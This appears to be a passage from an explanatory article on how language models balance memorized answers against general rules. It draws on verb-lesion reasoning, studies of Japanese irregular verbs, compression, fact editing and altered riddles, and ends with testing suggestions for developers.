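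| | Support from pool A | Support from pool B | Threshold | Intact total | Total without A | Total without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce verbs | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 (98%) | 3 (95%) | 0 (50%) |
| Irregular verbs | 3.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 (96%) | −0.4 (40%) | 2.2 (90%) |

This graded system reproduces all six accuracies. Its pools nearly meet the definition of separate routes, because each lesion mostly lowers accuracy on one kind of verb. But neither pool handles only one kind, and nothing in the system looks up a word or applies a symbolic rule.

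### Results that would strengthen each reading

Making both lesions at once would help distinguish two modules from two shared pools. In the graded example, removing both pools reduces the totals to −1 for nonce verbs and −1.4 for irregular ones, so accuracy falls to 27% and 20%. If instead the small side effects were chance and each kind of verb depends on only one of the damaged parts, accuracy should stay near 50% on nonce verbs and 40% on irregular ones, because adding the other lesion would remove nothing that those verbs use. The single lesions can't show this so clearly, because losing pool A lowers accuracy on nonce verbs by only three percentage points when the rest of the system is intact.

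The case for two mechanisms would be even stronger if lesion A harmed "kept" and "went" equally, after matching for frequency, and had no effect on nonce verbs that sound like irregular ones. If the system is graded instead, lesion A should harm "kept" less than "went", because "kept" shares more with regular verbs, and should make "splung" a less likely past tense for "spling". Frequency should also still matter among the rarest regular verbs.

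If the evidence favours two mechanisms, the next question is how they interact. The best evidence for override would be a lesion in the later layers that turned "went" into "goed", provided that the regular ending was already detectable in earlier layers and that deleting it there prevented the error. For switching, the best evidence would be a component that controls which mechanism runs. Changing its activation should make an undamaged model output "goed", with no trace of the regular form beforehand.

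The capitals and sums would show whether lesion A affects more than verbs. If the model could no longer name Canberra as Australia's capital but could still do sums, irregular verbs and facts would seem to share a route for recall. If it could still name capitals, the lesion would have damaged something specific to words. The model could then have separate routes for "went" and "walked" without having one route for all facts and another for all rules.

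## What each answer predicts about model failures

Nobody has run this verb experiment on a pretrained model, but the three hypotheses also predict different mistakes in ordinary use. Developers disturb a model's memory when they compress the model or edit a fact in it. Users can make a memorized answer wrong by changing a detail in a famous puzzle.

### Predicted mistakes

If stored forms override the rule, a model whose memory of "went" weakens should produce "goed". If the model instead switches between memory and the rule, it should produce a wrong form or none, unless it also stops recognizing the verb as irregular. In a graded system, damage should affect rare verbs most and cause the model to give some regular verbs irregular endings.

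Most facts don't follow from a rule, so a model that forgets one has no regular answer to fall back on, as it would have "goed" if it forgot "went". With "went", the stored answer is right and the rule gives the wrong one, but when a familiar puzzle is altered, the stored answer is wrong and the model has to work out the right one.

| Situation | Switching | Override | Graded system |
|---|---|---|---|
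| Developers edit many facts | Rules survive | Rules survive, unless the edit damages steps that memory shares with the rule | Damage spreads, first to similar items |
| A user alters a famous puzzle | The old answer, if the puzzle still looks familiar | The old answer, although the model has computed the new one | The old answer, more often for well-known puzzles and small changes |

### An irregular pattern in Japanese

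Most Japanese verbs in "-eru" form the past tense by replacing "-ru" with "-ta", so "taberu" ("eat") becomes "tabeta". A few double the consonant, so "akirekaeru" ("be shocked") becomes "akirekaetta". Wen Zhang's *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* counts 37 of these among 3,958 verbs, or 0.9%. Zhang trained two small transformers that read and write verbs one character at a time. One can copy characters from the verb, and the other comes from a benchmark that never puts the same verb in both training and test data.

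Over five training runs, both models averaged about 97% accuracy. The 37-verb subtype caused 30% of the copying model's errors and 43% of the other model's. Zhang measures this concentration as

disparity ratio = share of errors / share of data

which gives about 34 and 48. A ratio of 1 would mean that the subtype caused no more errors than its size predicts.

The usual mistake was "akirekaeta", which has the same ending as "tabeta" and so resembles "goed". But each verb has only one past tense in the data, so the test verbs were new to the models, and the mistake shows what they do without a stored form rather than what happens when a stored form fails. The models also sometimes made the opposite mistake, doubling the consonant in regular verbs, as in "okitta" for "okita". This is more informative, because a graded system should make such errors and a rule that ignores irregular verbs should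 not. However, doubling also occurs in another large class of regular verbs, so the models may have applied the wrong regular pattern.

Zhang also retrained the models without the subtype. The second model's accuracy rose by 2.02 percentage points, compared with 1.22 when Zhang removed all the irregular verbs. The copying model gained 1.00 and 0.97 points. If rare exceptions make other verbs harder to learn, the two kinds of verb probably share weights. But Zhang ran each condition only once and removed the same verbs from the test set, which has only about 390 verbs. Judging from the accuracies, the second model made one error without the subtype and four without any irregular verbs. The copying model made four errors in both conditions, so its two gains differ only because the test sets were slightly different sizes.

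*When Irregularity Helps* (Zhang, 2026), an earlier analysis, reports the copying model's accuracy without the subtype as 99.98% instead of 98.98%. The lower figure must be closer to the true value, since a single error among 390 verbs would reduce accuracy to 99.74%. The earlier analysis also attributes a much smaller share of that model's errors to the subtype, 15.8%. Both analyses find that errors concentrate in this subtype, but the evidence that it disrupts other verbs is weak.

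### Compression and rare facts

Developers make models cheaper to run by pruning, which deletes weights, or by quantization, which stores numbers less precisely. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight open models in seven ways, including random noise, pruning and quantization. They tested 16 tasks with short answers. After correcting for guessing, they found that performance roughly followed

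share of original score kept = exp(−fragility × damage)

The type of damage mostly affected how fast a model declined, not which tasks failed first. Tasks were more fragile when the intact model favoured the right answer by a smaller margin, and fragility was roughly proportional to 1/margin². If a task with a fragility of 0.5 keeps 61% of its score at a given level of damage, a task with half the margin has a fragility of 2 and keeps only 14%.

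Rare facts also failed earlier. Among capitals the intact model knew, those that occur more often with their country in a large public collection of training text tended to survive longer (median correlation 0.42). When damaged models chose wrongly from a list, they picked the most common wrong answer 48–62% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. So when a model loses a fact that it can't work out from a rule, it tends to give a familiar answer instead.

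Perplexity, an ordinary measure of model quality, can understate this loss. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the activations of four models to four bits. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6–16%, but accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10–23%. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three models knew as one that they all knew. Random noise of the same size removed the same kind of fact.

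Frequency effects alone can't show that a model lacks a separate store for facts. A graded system predicts that rare facts will be lost first, which fits GPT-J's sensitivity to word frequency, but a separate memory can also lose rare facts first. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) studies models with built-in lookup tables. Removing the table from one model lowered accuracy by 12.0 points across 40 tasks, whereas rounding its entries to two bits lowered it by only 0.34 points. In another model, one method of compressing the table caused more errors on questions about less popular people and things.

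Not every study finds that rare facts suffer most. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested 11 compression methods on three models and found that accuracy fell proportionally less for obscure subjects than for popular ones. Wang and Bagci point out that this study grouped questions by the popularity of the subject, not the answer, and a question about an obscure person can have a common answer, such as "politician". In Wang and Bagci's own data, the frequency of the capital (the answer) predicted whether a fact survived compression when they held the frequency of the country (the subject) constant, but the country's frequency did not predict survival when they held the capital's constant.

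Wang and Bagci also object that the comparison included facts the intact models did not know. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues report uneven losses even among questions a model had answered correctly. After mild layer removal, one model lost 19.1% of its previously correct answers about obscure subjects but 38–40% of those about other subjects. The order was less consistent on a second benchmark.

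Researchers also disagree about whether compression harms factual recall or reasoning more. *UniComp* (2026) reports that a pruned Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that factual recall drops abruptly while reasoning declines slowly.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the conflict. *UniComp* tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and guessing among four options gives 25%. If accuracy falls from 65% to 45%, the model keeps 69% of its score but only half of its advantage over guessing. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of what suffers most from damage. When they corrected for guessing or compared tasks with the same answer format, nine differences shrank, vanished or reversed. A difference between a multiple-choice knowledge test and a written reasoning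 test is therefore poor evidence that compression damaged one route.

### Side effects of editing facts

If models store facts separately from rules, developers should be able to change many facts without making a model worse at mathematics. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) tested this with four editing methods on Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. The models became much worse at school mathematics, judging sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another after thousands of simultaneous edits with two established methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They kept nearly all of these abilities after 10,000 edits with the paper's own method.

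The first result looks more like general damage than a graded spread from one fact to similar ones, because the three tests have little in common with the edited facts. The second shows that a method can change a model's factual answers without harming these abilities. But a successful edit is weak evidence about where the facts are stored.

Damage that depends on how an edited fact relates to others would be better evidence for a graded system. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports one such pattern, in which updates to popular facts spread more errors. Unlearning methods, which are meant to remove information instead of replacing it, can cause similar damage. For example, the edit by Merullo and colleagues suppressed recitation but also weakened arithmetic.

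### Altered versions of familiar problems

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so the dates add up. They made 30 such pairs and gave every riddle ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning turned off. The models got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered versions. People got 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right.

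In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if the riddle still had a trick. This could come from a general habit of treating anything that sounds like a riddle as a trick question, but memory of particular riddles seems to matter too. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. Stronger memorization was associated with 43% higher odds of solving that riddle and 24% lower odds of solving its altered version.

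*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) shows that models can often do the reasoning an altered puzzle needs. Every model did better when the researchers changed the altered puzzle's setting so the puzzle no longer resembled the original. The familiar wording seems to trigger a stored answer in place of the correct one, which is consistent with all three hypotheses.

The same failure appears in mathematics. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) tested models on competition problems made contradictory by an added premise. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small reasoning model, never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts, and in 44% of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, detected contradictions less often in problems whose text it could predict more easily, a sign of familiarity. The correlation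 was only 0.256, and differences in problem length explained part of it.

The strongest current models still make this kind of mistake occasionally. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, more than half of which included images. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly. Across all 18 models, about 8% of wrong answers, or less than 1% of all answers, solved the familiar version of a problem or accepted a false premise. Most of the prompts were not altered versions of famous puzzles, so the rate on altered puzzles could be much higher.

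### What reasoning and tools can hide

A model that writes out intermediate steps can recover a fact it fails to recall directly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it after reading the text that precedes it in the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written-out reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly.

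The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two prompts, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four differently worded questions. Still, large models evidently fail to recall some facts they have stored, as did the small model that learned invented capitals. A model that answers correctly after reasoning may still be unable to recall the fact directly.

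Reasoning can also fix a failure to apply a rule. Kelly and colleagues grouped their prompts into sets of four similar problems and counted a set as passed only if the model solved every problem in it on four separate attempts. On mathematical and symbolic tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% of the sets with high reasoning effort but only 55.1% with low effort. On visual tasks, the difference was only about three points. But reasoning doesn't always correct a misleading memory. In the 2025 study of altered puzzles, even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time.

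External tools can hide either kind of failure. A search engine can supply a fact the model has lost, and a program can apply a rule the model can't. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) tested models on tax law by asking for an answer directly or having the model translate the case into Prolog, a programming language for logic. Answering directly, Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.85% on whether a conclusion followed, but it showed signs of having seen about 90% of the test. With Prolog it scored 86.80%, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 83.80%, and Claude showed much less sign of having seen the test. Using Prolog makes memorized answers less useful, but since Prolog applies the law, a correct answer shows only that the model translated the case well.

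### Predictions that developers can use now

A developer who compresses a model should expect it to lose rare answers before common ones, and should test the two separately. Wang and Bagci also measured four tasks on each compressed model and used fragility scores from earlier damage to predict accuracy on the other twelve. The typical error was 11–12 percentage points, compared with 20–21 for a forecast that assumed every task would decline equally. The method works for short answers in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it does not cover long chains of reasoning, which became more fragile under pruning.

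Developers can also pair each familiar test problem with an altered version and a reworded copy of the altered version. If a model fails the altered version but solves the reworded copy, its memory of the original is probably interfering. After editing facts, developers should test unrelated abilities with reasoning and tools both on and off.

The evidence that a model falls back on a rule when it can't use a memorized answer so far comes from small networks that learned sums and from an image classifier. So a developer who removes a memorized wrong answer from a language model can't assume that the model will then give the right one.
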